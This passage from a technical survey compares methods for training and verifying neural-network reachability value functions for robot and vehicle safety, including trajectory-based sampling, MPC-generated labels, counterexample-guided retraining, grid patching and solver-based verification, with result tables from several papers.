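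In larger systems, the control can be computed with Pontryagin's maximum principle. The principle adds a vector $p$, the costate, which starts at the contact point as the gradient of the constraint and evolves backward in time with the state. At each moment, the control maximises the dot product of $p$ and the state's velocity. Dallas and colleagues find contact points by gradient descent from random starts, integrate the state and costate backward from them, and add the visited states to DeepReach's training set.

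They tested this on an eight-variable model of a car on an oval track. In every run, 40% of the points came from the interior of the safe set. The other 60% came either from grazing trajectories or from uniform sampling of the boundary, with up to 10 cm of sideways noise. They trained four networks for each configuration and compared the learned safe sets with that of a larger DeepReach network trained for 300,000 epochs. The overlap below is the intersection of the two safe sets divided by their union.

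| Hidden layers | Epochs | Overlap, uniform boundary points | Overlap, grazing trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

With two layers and 30,000 epochs, the failure rate fell from 66% to 30%. The gap between the two sampling methods narrowed with longer training, which suggests that grazing trajectories mainly speed up learning. They also helped at longer horizons, lowering the failure rate from 35% to 16% at 4.5 seconds and from 47% to 36% at 6 seconds.

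The derivation assumes smooth dynamics and constraints and no disturbance. It gives conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, so a trajectory that meets them need not lie on the boundary. The derivation also does not apply to a machine that can reverse its velocity instantly, because such a machine can reach the edge at any angle and still turn back.

### Steering trajectories with the current network

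Steer2Reach (Park and Tu, August 2026) simulates forward from random states and needs no contact points. It borrows the use of simulated trajectories from solvers for stochastic differential equations, which recover an equation's solution from random trajectories, but it still trains the network on the ordinary residual. Each iteration has five steps.

1. Draw 512 starting states uniformly from the domain.
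2. At each state, use the gradient of the current network to compute the control $u_\theta$ that maximises $H_\theta$ and the disturbance $d_\theta$ that minimises it.
3. Move every trajectory forward by one time step and add noise:
$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta t\,f(x_k,u_\theta,d_\theta)+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\xi_k,$$
where $\xi_k$ is a vector of standard normal random numbers. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the horizon ends.
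4. Collect all the visited states with their times and pick 4,096 of them at random.
5. Compute the average squared residual at these points, update the network once with the points held fixed, and start again with new trajectories.

The main experiments use 50 time steps and $\sigma=0.01$. Over a horizon of one second, this noise alone would move a coordinate by about 0.01, so most of the variety comes from the random starting states. The best noise level varied by problem, and shorter time steps did not always lower the error.

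In Example B, steering puts more samples within 0.0006 of the origin, where the equation fails. Over a horizon of 2 time units, trajectories from uniform starting states spend about 20% of their time at the origin. With 50 steps, they overshoot it by up to 0.04 and jump back and forth, so few of their points land in the region where the equation fails. Still, a batch of 4,096 contains about 12 such points, while a uniform batch contains one about half the time.

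A wrong gradient matters less here than in a safety test, because the rollout only determines where to evaluate the residual, which is a valid training signal at any state. A weak disturbance can still keep the sampled points out of regions where they are needed. The method also does not favour trajectories that start near the boundary.

### Rollouts that supply labels

Rollouts can also supply target values. In example B, training on the rollout's margin of 0.5 would directly correct the learned value at $x=1.4$, where extra collocation points would barely help.

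*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) adds such labels to DeepReach for systems without a disturbance. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of controls by simulating the future. The paper's version draws a random state and time, simulates 100 random control sequences and keeps the one with the largest safety margin. It then tries 100 variations of that sequence, and so on for ten rounds. The best margin becomes the label $\hat V$. States along the best trajectory also receive labels, so 300 starting states gave about 10,000 labels for a vertical drone.

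Training begins with 20,000 iterations on the labels alone. The next phase adds the residual at uniformly drawn points and extends the time interval backward from $T$, as in DeepReach. A random search over a long horizon gives poor labels, so the program computes new ones each time the interval has grown by 0.2 seconds. It simulates only 0.2 seconds for each new label and uses the learned value at the end of the rollout for the rest of the horizon. Apart from simulation error, the original labels can only be too low, as with any rollout without a disturbance. The new labels can also be too high because they include the network's errors. On the drone, computing new labels still reduced the mean squared error from 0.2285 to 0.009.

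The final 10,000 iterations penalise false-safe errors. Where the network gives a positive value and the label is negative, the loss becomes

$$100\,\big|\hat V-V_\theta\big|\,V_\theta,$$

while other errors count as $|\hat V-V_\theta|$. The extra factor is $100\,V_\theta$, so the penalty exceeds the ordinary loss only where $V_\theta$ is above 0.01. False-safe errors right at the learned boundary count for less than before.

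For a small model race car called F1Tenth, Feng, Qiu and Bansal measured the share of the state space that they could certify as at least 99.9% safe by testing random rollouts.

| Training | Vertical drone | Quadrotor, 13 variables | Car, 7 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach with exact terminal condition | 0% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Labels only | 0% | 43.0% | 0% |
| Labels and residual, all stages | 24.6% | 93.7% | 76.1% |
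| Without the final stage | 24.4% | 93.2% | 66.5% |
| Without training on labels first | 24.0% | 93.9% | 65.6% |
| Without the time curriculum | 23.5% | 0% | 0% |

The drone's figures cover a range of engine strengths, for which the true safe share is 26.2%. The labels-only runs used about 10 million labels for the drone and 15 million for the quadrotor, far more than the full method, so the labels do not replace the residual. The number of labels still matters, since the method certified none of the car's state space with 150,000 starting states but 76% with 300,000.

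The final stage helped only on the car. A similar penalty had a clearer effect in the later gradient-free solver, where removing it reduced the share of successful runs on a narrow road from 99.7% to 85.5%. Feng, Sahin and colleagues ran the MPC-guided method on a quadrotor that has to fly through a gate and could not certify any part of its learned safe set. They attribute the failure to the sine network, which produced ripples near the sharp edges of the gate.

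### Labels against an opponent

With a disturbance, a label needs two good players. In MADR (MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach), Teoh and colleagues search for one player's moves at a time and let the current network choose the other's. One set of labels comes from searching for the best control against $d_\theta$, and the other from searching for the worst disturbance against $u_\theta$. If both searches were perfect, the labels would enclose the true value:

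$$\min_d J(u_\theta,d)\;\le\; V\;\le\;\max_u J(u,d_\theta).$$

The loss pulls the network towards both labels, and the gap between them closes as the network's two policies approach optimal play. Each search tries a limited number of sequences, so the labels may not enclose $V$. The searches need the network to provide the opponent, so training starts with the residual alone and the program collects the first labels later.

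In a chase between two wheeled robots, the true unsafe region fills 7.51% of the space that Teoh and colleagues evaluated. The unsafe region learned by MADR fills 7.82%, compared with 4.60% for plain DeepReach and 0.37% for ISAACS, the method with a trained opponent. DeepReach therefore missed at least 39% of the unsafe states. The paper reports an overlap with the true unsafe region of 0.997 for MADR, 0.969 for DeepReach and 0.928 for ISAACS, but these numbers match the overlap of the safe sets, which fill most of the space. Given the volumes above, the overlap of the unsafe regions can be at most 0.96 for MADR, 0.61 for DeepReach and 0.05 for ISAACS.

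MADR also works on systems with too many dimensions for grid solvers. On a 13-dimensional quadrotor in adversarial wind, it kept 98.9% of 100,000 trajectories safe, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. In a 20-dimensional chase between two drones, MADR's evader lost 4% of 100 runs against MADR's pursuer, and the DeepReach evader lost 10%. The drone chase had no reference opponent like the grid pursuer that exposed most of the evader's failures in the robot chase.

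### The Steer2Reach comparison

Park and Tu compared four methods on five systems, with three random seeds each. Three use the same kind of network and about the same number of collocation points, and differ only in whether they choose the points uniformly, by RAD, or by steering. The fourth is MPC-guided DeepReach, run with its published code and default settings. It adds labels, a curriculum and the final stage.

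For a million starting states, they compared the sign of the learned value with the outcome of a rollout under the learned controller. In the table, precision is the share of predicted-safe states whose rollouts stayed safe. Overlap measures how closely the set of predicted-safe states matches the set whose rollouts stayed safe. "Stayed safe" is the share of all starting states whose rollouts avoided failure. Relative error compares the learned value with a reference solution where one exists.

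| System | Sampling | Precision | Overlap | Stayed safe | Relative error | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone, 2D | Uniform | 0.833 | 0.827 | 50.9% | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| | RAD | 0.859 | 0.851 | 52.9% | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| | MPC-guided | 0.983 | 0.969 | 57.5% | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| | Steered | 0.978 | 0.975 | 57.5% | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Air3D, 3D | Uniform | 1.000 | 0.970 | 91.8% | 0.062 | 1.1 |
| | RAD | 1.000 | 0.959 | 92.3% | 0.070 | 1.9 |
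| | MPC-guided | 1.000 | 0.991 | 91.9% | 0.036 | 6.3 |
| | Steered | 1.000 | 0.985 | 92.0% | 0.027 | 3.2 |
| F1Tenth car, 7D | Uniform | 0.706 | 0.701 | 66.8% | – | 47 |
| | RAD | 0.421 | 0.417 | 40.2% | – | 53 |
| | MPC-guided | 0.979 | 0.960 | 82.1% | – | 306 |
| | Steered | 0.750 | 0.736 | 71.9% | – | 106 |
| Quadrotor, 13D | Uniform | 0.914 | 0.910 | 87.2% | – | 48 |
| | RAD | 0.900 | 0.896 | 86.2% | – | 53 |
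| | MPC-guided | 0.990 | 0.988 | 94.6% | – | 118 |
| | Steered | 0.977 | 0.954 | 92.4% | – | 87 |
| Publisher-subscriber, 40D | Uniform | 0.000 | 0.000 | 38.8% | 1.77 | 18 |
| | RAD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 23.2% | 2.25 | 23 |
| | MPC-guided | 0.997 | 0.983 | 39.7% | 0.57 | 83 |
| | Steered | 0.998 | 0.988 | 39.9% | 0.10 | 51 |

The formula Park and Tu print for precision is the formula for recall, which measures what share of the states that stayed safe the network had predicted to be safe. The other columns show that the reported values are precision, so the formula is a misprint. If the values were recall, the RAD network would have classified more than 96% of the Air3D states as safe. It can classify at most 95.1% as safe, because collisions fill 4.9% of the domain and the form of the network prevents it from classifying any collision state as safe.

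Among the methods that differ only in sampling, steering has the best overlap and the lowest value error wherever there is a reference. Its advantage is largest in the 40-dimensional system, in which one "publisher" variable influences 39 "subscribers". Uniform sampling and RAD have errors above 1 there, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. On the car, steering's lead over uniform sampling is within the spread between seeds (the standard deviation for uniform sampling is 0.074).

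Steering has a lower value error than MPC-guided DeepReach on all three systems with a reference and takes less time on all five. MPC guidance is more precise on the quadrotor and far more precise on the car, perhaps partly because its final stage targets false-safe errors directly.

RAD does worse than uniform sampling on the car, the quadrotor and the 40-dimensional system. Park and Tu tried only one setting, $k=c=1$, so another might work better. None of the three methods used a time curriculum, and the uniform baseline also lacked DeepReach's sine activations. Without a curriculum, RAD can concentrate on early times before the network has learned the later ones. Part of steering's advantage may therefore come from serving the same purpose as a curriculum, since each trajectory connects early states with the later ones their values depend on.

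The rollouts on Air3D are a lenient test because the same network steers both the evader and its pursuer. If the reference tube mentioned earlier, which fills 8.6% of the space, applies to this setup, even a perfect evader could guarantee safety from only 91.4% of the states. All four methods score higher than that. RAD scores highest and has the largest value error, so its score probably reflects a weak pursuer.

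### Why steering fails on the car

On the car, the steered network classified about 94% of the states as safe, but its own controller failed from a quarter of them. Park and Tu suspect that the simulation is the cause. It switches between two sets of equations at 0.5 m/s, and the set used above that speed contains terms that grow as $1/v$ and $1/v^2$ when the speed $v$ falls.

The published parameters show how severe the problem is. At a steady 0.5 m/s, the tyres damp the yaw rate (the speed at which the car rotates) at about 227 per second. With 50 steps over one second, each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so one step of the simulation multiplies the yaw rate by about

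$$1-0.02\times 227\approx -3.5.$$

In the simulation, a yaw rate of 1 radian per second becomes −3.5 after one step and 12.5 after two, which is beyond the domain's limit of 5. The real car would stop rotating. At this speed, the simulation is stable only with steps below about 0.009 seconds. With steps of 0.02 seconds, it is stable only above roughly 1.1 m/s.

MPC-guided DeepReach uses the same time step but is less sensitive to bad rollouts. It samples its residual points uniformly, so a bad rollout can make some labels inaccurate but doesn't affect the location of those points. In Steer2Reach, the rollouts determine the location of all training points.

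Park and Tu tried three ways to keep the points inside the domain. Moving stray points back to the edge, either after the rollout or at every step, piled them up there. Discarding stray points removed mostly late states and left too many near the start of the trajectories. None of the three restored the performance. The experiments with different time steps cover only the systems with a reference solution, so they don't show whether a shorter step would be enough for the car.

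## Retraining the network on the errors found

What the network learns depends on which states are sampled for training and on the loss used at each one. At an ordinary collocation point, the loss is the residual. Because a counterexample is a state that has failed a particular test, the program must also determine how long to keep it, how often to train on it, and whether to raise or lower the value there.

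### Storing and mixing counterexamples

In each iteration of fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues' program searches from 1,000 starting points by boundary-guided backtracking and adds the counterexamples it finds to a dataset, which also includes counterexamples from the verifier. It then updates the network on a random sample from that dataset. The learning rate is 0.0001, a third of the rate in the initial training.

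As the dataset grows, each state is used in fewer updates. If the dataset holds 50,000 states and each update uses 1,000, a new counterexample appears in about one update in 50. This hardly matters when a search finds hundreds of similar counterexamples at once, but a verifier may return only one per call. Solanki and colleagues sample new training states close to each one their verifier returns. If they added 100 such states to a dataset of this size, each update would include about two of them.

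Whether it is safe to train on a counterexample's neighbours depends on the loss. The residual is a valid training signal at every state, so adding neighbours at worst wastes computation. A loss that lowers the value is justified only at states that fail the test, and these can form a very thin strip. In example A, with 2 time units left and steps of 0.05, the states that fail the one-step condition lie between 2.8 and 2.805, so only 5% of the points within 0.05 of the counterexample $x=2.802$ fail it. A program that trains on neighbours with such a loss should therefore test each one first. Yang and colleagues rely on their many starting points to supply nearby counterexamples.

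The fine-tuning loss leaves out the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so the learned values no longer have to match actual margins, and only their sign is meaningful. The sign is enough for the paper's safety filter, which switches to a fixed backup controller if the next state would leave the learned safe set. A filter that uses the gradient of $V_\theta$ to choose controls would need more than the sign.

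*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* keeps ordinary samples in every batch and adds replayed copies of the worst violations. It trains one network for many obstacle layouts, so a counterexample consists of a state, a time and up to six nearby obstacles. The network receives only the obstacles near the robot, in coordinates that move with the robot. A violation is therefore the same size in every scene with the same local arrangement, and correcting it once corrects it in all of those scenes.

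### Losses with and without the right value

A loss such as $|V_\theta-\hat V|$ moves the network's output towards a label $\hat V$, whether the output is too high or too low. A rollout or an optimiser can supply this label, but a violated inequality cannot.

In example A, the learned value at $x=2.802$ with 2 time units left is 0.002, while the true value is −0.198. A rollout with the disturbance at full strength ends with a margin of −0.198, so using that margin as the training label corrects the whole error. The one-step condition also fails at this state, because the learned value one step later is −0.003. Lowering the value at $x$ by 0.002 is enough to satisfy the condition but removes only 1% of the error.

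Suppose each round of retraining lowers the values just enough to remove all current counterexamples, at every time in the horizon. The learned front at 2 time units then moves outward by 0.005 per round and takes 40 rounds to get from 2.8 to the correct position at 3. This is one round per time step, because each round extends the correction back from the terminal time by one step.

The inequality also does not determine which of the two values is wrong. Raising the later value by slightly more than 0.003 would remove the counterexample too, but would create another false-safe state.

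The inequality is always correct because the true value function satisfies it everywhere. A label can be wrong, especially when there is a disturbance, and the network then learns that error.

### Why the learned safe set shrinks

Yang and colleagues use one loss for each of their two conditions. A constraint counterexample is a failure state with a positive learned value, and an invariance counterexample is a state in the learned safe set whose successor lies outside it. In the sign convention used here, the losses are

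$$L_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{con}}}\sum_{i} V_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{\text{con}}\big),$$

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{inv}}}\sum_{i}\Big[V_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{\text{inv}}\big)-V_\theta\big(f_\pi(x^{(i)}_{\text{inv}})\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\pi(x)$ is again the state one step later under the fixed controller $\pi$.

Minimising $L_{\text{con}}$ lowers the value at failure states. This is always correct at the counterexample itself, but the network uses the same weights for all states, so the values of safe states just outside the obstacle tend to fall too.

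Minimising $L_{\text{inv}}$ lowers the value at the counterexample relative to the value at its successor. The loss depends only on the difference, so it does not limit how far both values can fall together. Suppose the two values are 0.02 and −0.03 before an update and −0.30 and −0.31 afterwards. The loss drops from 0.05 to 0.01, and the counterexample disappears because the network no longer classifies the state as safe. If both states are safe, the update turns one correct answer into a false alarm and makes an existing false alarm worse. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the severe shrinkage they observed.

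Neither formula has a cutoff, so a stored counterexample would keep changing the network's values after its error has been corrected. The program might skip such states, since only a few counterexamples take part in each update in the later iterations on Robot Arm, and most of those come from the verifier.

Retraining can shrink the learned safe set, and the counterexamples do little to reverse this. Both conditions apply only inside the learned safe set, so every counterexample lies there. A safe state that drops out of the set can therefore never become a counterexample, and the invariance loss can bring it back only if it is the successor of a counterexample.

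### Bringing safe states back

Earlier researchers counteracted the shrinkage by raising the value at random states. With signs converted, this adds the term

$$L_{\text{rnd}}=-\frac{\alpha}{N_{\text{rnd}}}\sum_i V_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{\text{rnd}}\big).$$

The random states include unsafe ones, so the term also creates new false-safe states, which the other losses then have to remove.

Yang and colleagues introduced entering-state regularisation, which raises the value only at states that appear to be safe. The method is based on a theorem. Let $S$ be a set of states from which the controller $\pi$ keeps the machine inside $S$ and out of the failure set forever. If a state $x$ outside $S$ is not a failure and its successor $f_\pi(x)$ lies in $S$, then $S\cup\{x\}$ has the same property, because the trajectory from $x$ enters $S$ after one step.

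In each iteration the program draws 1,000 random states and keeps those that satisfy

$$l(x)\ge\delta,\qquad V_\theta(x)\le 0,\qquad V_\theta(f_\pi(x))\ge\delta,$$

with $\delta=0.01$. These are the entering states. The loss then gains the term

$$L_{\text{ent}}=-\frac{\alpha}{N_{\text{ent}}}\sum_i V_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_{\text{ent}}\big),\qquad \alpha=0.1.$$

The margin $\delta$ is there because raising the value at one state also raises it at neighbouring states, some of which may be unsafe. Once the network classifies an entering state as safe, it no longer meets the conditions, so the term stops acting on it. States one step further back may then meet them, so the learned safe set can grow backward along the trajectories.

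The theorem assumes that $S$ is safe, but the program applies it to a learned safe set that still contains errors. Suppose that under the fixed controller a point drifts left by 0.05 per step until it reaches the failure set at $x=1$, and that the network wrongly classifies the interval from 2.0 to 2.5 as safe. The state 2.53 moves to 2.48, inside this interval. If the learned value at 2.48 is at least 0.01, the program treats 2.53 as an entering state and raises its value, even though the point will reach the failure set. At the left end of the interval, 2.02 moves out to 1.97 and is therefore an invariance counterexample. If the invariance loss lowers the value at 2.02, the false-safe interval can shift to the right instead of disappearing.

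Yang and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare. The initial training puts the learned safe set close to the true one, and fine-tuning soon makes it smaller than the true one, so most entering states are in fact safe.

The method can restore only states whose trajectories lead into the current learned safe set. It therefore cannot restore any part of a safe region that trajectories never leave if the network has lost the whole region, and it cannot restore any state at all if the learned safe set is empty.

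### Results on nine control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the nine control tasks they had used to test their search, the Cersyve-9 benchmark. They measured how many of the truly safe states the final network classified as safe. They counted a state as truly safe if a 100-step rollout under the fixed controller contained no failure. In the table, "none", "random" and "entering" refer to the term added to counter shrinkage, and iterations are in thousands. The verifier calls are for the full method, which uses entering states.

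| Task | Safe share, none | Safe share, random | Safe share, entering | Iterations, none | Iterations, random | Iterations, entering | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 0.897 | 0.960 | 0.940 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 0.856 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Unicycle | 0.671 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 1 |
| Lane Keep | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 4 |
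| Quadrotor | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.906 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Cart Pole | 0.014 | 0.207 | 0.404 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Point Mass | 0.180 | 0.549 | 0.594 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 4 |
| Robot Arm | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.403 | 3.5 | 79.3 | 25.2 | 15 |
| Robot Dog | 0.659 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 6.3 | 2 |

Without a term against shrinkage, the network kept 53% of the safe states on average and almost none on Cart Pole and Robot Arm. Raising the values of random states brought the average to 72%, and raising those of entering states brought it to 75%. Cart Pole accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two methods.

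Yang and colleagues also argue that random states make fine-tuning harder because they add more unsafe states. In support of this, random states needed more iterations than entering states on Cart Pole, Robot Arm and Robot Dog, but they needed fewer on Unicycle, Lane Keep and Point Mass. The paper does not report how much the results vary across random seeds, so small differences in either direction are weak evidence.

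On Robot Arm, the share of safe states fell quickly in the first 10,000 iterations, when the search found many counterexamples. After that, the search found hardly any, and the program called the verifier often. The remaining errors were hard to find, but correcting them barely reduced the share of safe states.

Retraining can also move the boundary of the safe set without shrinking the set much. For Robot Dog, Yang and colleagues compared the retrained network with an earlier, unverified one that had served as a safety filter on a real robot. On a trajectory they chose that ends in failure, the earlier network classified the starting state as safe and switched to unsafe only partway along, while the retrained network classified every state as unsafe. In the plotted slice of the state space, the retrained network excluded unsafe states on one side of the obstacle and admitted additional safe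 states on the other.

### When no state counts as safe

The final share of 0.000 on Robot Arm came from a network that had passed verification. The one-step conditions apply only to states that the network classifies as safe. When the safe set is empty, the search has no states to start from, the verifier correctly proves both conditions, and the loop ends. The loop took 3,500 iterations to reach this result on Robot Arm, about a seventh of the number the full method needed to produce a useful safe set.

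A stricter safety test would not help, because the network classifies no unsafe states as safe. Only testing states outside the learned safe set reveals the problem. The rollouts behind the table do test these states, but Yang and colleagues used them for evaluation, not to decide when to end the loop.

### What the benchmark covers

The tasks have two to six state variables, and each value network has two hidden layers of 32 units. The controller is linear on eight tasks and a neural network on Robot Dog. It is fixed in advance, so the shares in the table refer to the states that this controller can keep safe. A better controller might keep more states safe, but verifying the best possible controller would be harder, because each check would include an optimisation over control inputs.

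The verifier handles only piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced every nonlinear motion model or constraint with a neural network. Only Double Integrator and Lane Keep needed no replacement. On the other seven tasks, the verified result applies to the replacement, so counterexamples may still exist under the actual equations.

In the journal version of the paper, Yang and colleagues describe a remedy that adds an unknown, bounded error to the predicted next state and requires the invariance condition to hold for every permitted error. This would cover both modelling mistakes and disturbances, but they left experiments with it to future work. They ran all their tests in simulation.

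### Rewarding a larger safe set directly

The method with replayed obstacle layouts builds the pressure against shrinkage into the main loss. Its network outputs several candidate functions and uses the largest of them as the learned value. Leaving aside some smoothing, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta\big]+\rho\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\mu-(\partial_t V_\theta+H_\theta)\big)^2\Big],\qquad \mu=0.02.$$

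The first part raises the value everywhere, much like the term for random states. The second part penalises a rate $\partial_t V_\theta+H_\theta$ below 0.02, so it takes effect shortly before the value can become too high. Unlike the losses of Yang and colleagues, this penalty no longer applies once a state satisfies the inequality by that margin. The program adjusts the weight $\rho$ during training to reach a target violation rate.

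The two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions but have a common optimum. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* considers functions that never exceed the margin $l$ and that satisfy $\partial_t V_\theta+H_\theta\ge 0$ wherever they classify a state as safe. For systems without a disturbance, it proves that no such function exceeds the true value on its learned safe set. On the true safe set, the upper limit of these functions is the true value. An empty safe set still satisfies the inequality, but it now scores poorly on the first part of the loss.

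The network's form keeps its value at or below the margin, apart from the effect of smoothing. One reason to use several candidates is that the maximum of two functions that satisfy the inequality also satisfies it, while their average may not.

The paper also gives a reason to prefer the inequality to the usual residual. Without a disturbance, any function that has bounded slopes, meets the terminal condition and satisfies the equation almost everywhere lies at or above the true value. Its errors at kinks therefore overstate safety. In Example B, the bias is reversed because only the disturbance acts.

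The paper treats the inequality as a training target and does not claim that the finished network satisfies it everywhere. The tests used a simple car model among obstacles, with a grid solution as the reference. In the settings with at most six obstacles near the car, the method was the only one of seven to pass a check for both false-safe states and collisions. The comparison was between complete methods, so it does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the network's design.

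Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, remove the need for separate rounds of verification. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the unsafe states from all the states a system can reach. Their loss covers whole sets of states and every condition the certificate has to meet, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid, whereas a loss on stored counterexamples can be zero while other states still fail. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that their training scales well with the number of state variables, though a barrier certificate, unlike a reachability value function, does not have to identify the largest safe set.

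### Patching the values on a grid

*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) presents HJ-Patch, an algorithm that corrects a table of the network's values without changing the network itself. HJ-Patch works on a grid of states and has four steps.

1. Evaluate the learned function at the grid nodes and mark those with $|V|\le\zeta$ as active, where $\zeta$ is a small threshold. If a verifier has already certified some of these nodes, leave them out.
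2. Update the value at each active node:
$$V(x)\leftarrow V(x)+\Delta\,\min\{0,\,H(x)\},\qquad H(x)=\max_u \nabla V\cdot f(x,u),$$
where $\Delta$ is a time step. The value stays the same wherever some control can keep it from falling.
3. Keep the nodes whose value fell, add their neighbours, and drop any that are no longer near the boundary. The neighbours matter because the grid computes gradients from differences between nodes, so a change at one node affects $H$ at the next.
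4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no active nodes remain.

If the algorithm converges, it returns the largest part of the original safe set within which some control can keep the machine forever. The paper proves this only for the grid nodes. Convergence may take infinitely many steps, so the program stops updating nodes whose values barely change. The empty set is also a valid answer under the proof, but the algorithm returns it only if no part of the original set qualifies.

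With this guarantee, the algorithm avoids the shrinkage that occurs in retraining, because it removes only the states it has to. But it never raises a value, so it cannot correct false-alarm states. It also assumes that the original safe set contains no failure states. Taking the smaller of $V_\theta$ and the margin $l$ at each node before the first step would ensure this.

On a cruise-control problem with two state variables, Tonkens and colleagues damaged a correct value function near part of its boundary. When used as a safety filter, the damaged function failed in 51 of 100 trajectories. After patching, it had no failures, and the algorithm needed only 0.85% as many updates as a computation on the whole grid.

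They then patched neural networks for two quadcopter models. The baseline, RefineCBF, starts from the same network but updates every node. The table gives the share of trajectories that became unsafe when the filter corrected a learned or standard linear controller.

| Model | Value function | Unsafe, learned controller | Unsafe, linear controller | Grid classified as safe | Node updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
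| 4 variables | Network | 66.1% | 52.7% | 31.5% | – |
| | Whole grid | 2.0% | 2.4% | 21.7% | 95 million |
| | Patched | 4.4% | 4.2% | 22.7% | 7.3 million |
| 6 variables | Network | 2.3% | 57.3% | 4.2% | – |
| | Whole grid | 6.1% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 1.6 billion |
| | Patched | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 16 million |

Patching took about a thirteenth as many updates as computing on the whole grid with four variables, and a hundredth as many with six. It lowered the failure rate in every case, but not to zero. Tonkens and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the coarse grid, which they had to use so that the whole-grid computation would finish.

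In theory, both computations should produce the same safe set. With six variables, the patched computation's set is about a third larger, yet it led to fewer failures. With the learned controller, the whole-grid computation did worse than the original network. A coarse grid introduces errors wherever it updates a value, so changing fewer nodes may have preserved more of what the network had learned correctly.

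Changing the value at one grid node does not affect distant nodes, whereas updating a network's weights can change the value anywhere. However, patching produces a table instead of a network, and fitting a new network to that table would reintroduce approximation errors. Tonkens and colleagues also estimate that patching lets grid methods handle only one or two more dimensions.

The slope of the patched function can also cause problems. With four variables, the function was steeper than the full solution just inside the safe set and flatter outside it. A machine that slipped out of the safe set therefore got little guidance back and spent longer in unsafe states. Tonkens and colleagues suggest replacing the patched values with the signed distance from the new boundary.

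*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to bounded disturbances and ran the updates while the machine was operating. In hardware tests, ground vehicles and quadcopters adapted to new obstacles and to wind that their models did not include. The paper also describes a second update rule, which caps the value at the margin $l$ but otherwise lets it rise or fall. On a fine enough grid, this rule can also recover safe states that the learned function had excluded.

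## Loops in which a verifier supplies the counterexamples

Retraining usually stops when a search finds no more counterexamples, but this does not prove that none remain. A verifier either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a loop that alternates between fitting a candidate and using a verifier to look for a counterexample to it.

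Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed CEGIS in the 2000s to write programs automatically. Suppose the task is to find an expression for the larger of two numbers $a$ and $b$. The synthesiser starts with one example, $a=3$ and $b=1$, and proposes the expression "$a$", which fits it. The verifier looks for inputs on which this is wrong and returns $a=1$ and $b=2$. The next candidate has to fit both examples, and the loop repeats until the verifier proves a candidate correct for all inputs, which often takes only a few well-chosen examples.

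In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao applied the loop to neural networks in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that is zero at a resting state and positive elsewhere, and that decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the machine settles to rest. The three trained a network to have these properties at sampled states, used a solver to find a state where the properties failed, and added that state to the training data. According to Yang and colleagues, the method worked on a humanoid model with six state variables, but training took hours and the verified region was small.

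A call to a verifier can take hours and may time out, leaving the loop with neither a proof nor a new state to train on.

### The query in CARe

CARe, the method of Solanki and colleagues, asks a solver called dReal for a state and time that satisfy

$$|V_\theta(x,T)-l(x)|>\varepsilon_1\quad\text{or}\quad|\rho_\theta(x,t)|>\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is their form of the residual. If no such point exists, the learned value is within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2(T-t)$ of the true value everywhere in the domain.

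To build the query, the program writes the network as one formula and differentiates it symbolically. The formula for $H_\theta$ already contains the best control and the worst disturbance, so a proof covers every permitted disturbance. The program splits the query into parts that run in parallel, for example one for residuals that are too high and one for those that are too low. When one part finds a counterexample, the others stop.

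A point that dReal returns may not be a real counterexample. The formulas contain sines and products, and no algorithm can decide every such formula exactly. dReal therefore solves a relaxed problem in which each inequality may be off by a small, user-chosen $\delta$. With $\varepsilon_2=0.2565$ and $\delta=0.001$, it could return a point where the residual is only 0.256.

A proof is still reliable because every solution of the exact problem also solves the relaxed one, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, the exact one has none either.

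Evaluating the network at a returned point shows whether the counterexample is real. But if the largest residual is just below the bound, dReal may keep returning false counterexamples and never certify the network. CARe's training leaves some margin, because fine-tuning ends only after the largest loss in the batch has been below 95% of $\varepsilon_2$ on more than 1,000 batches. The training loss also adds this largest loss to the batch average.

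When dReal finds a counterexample, the program returns to fine-tuning and draws 10% of its samples near that point. The rest come from the whole domain, which helps keep the network accurate elsewhere.

### Five rounds on a double integrator

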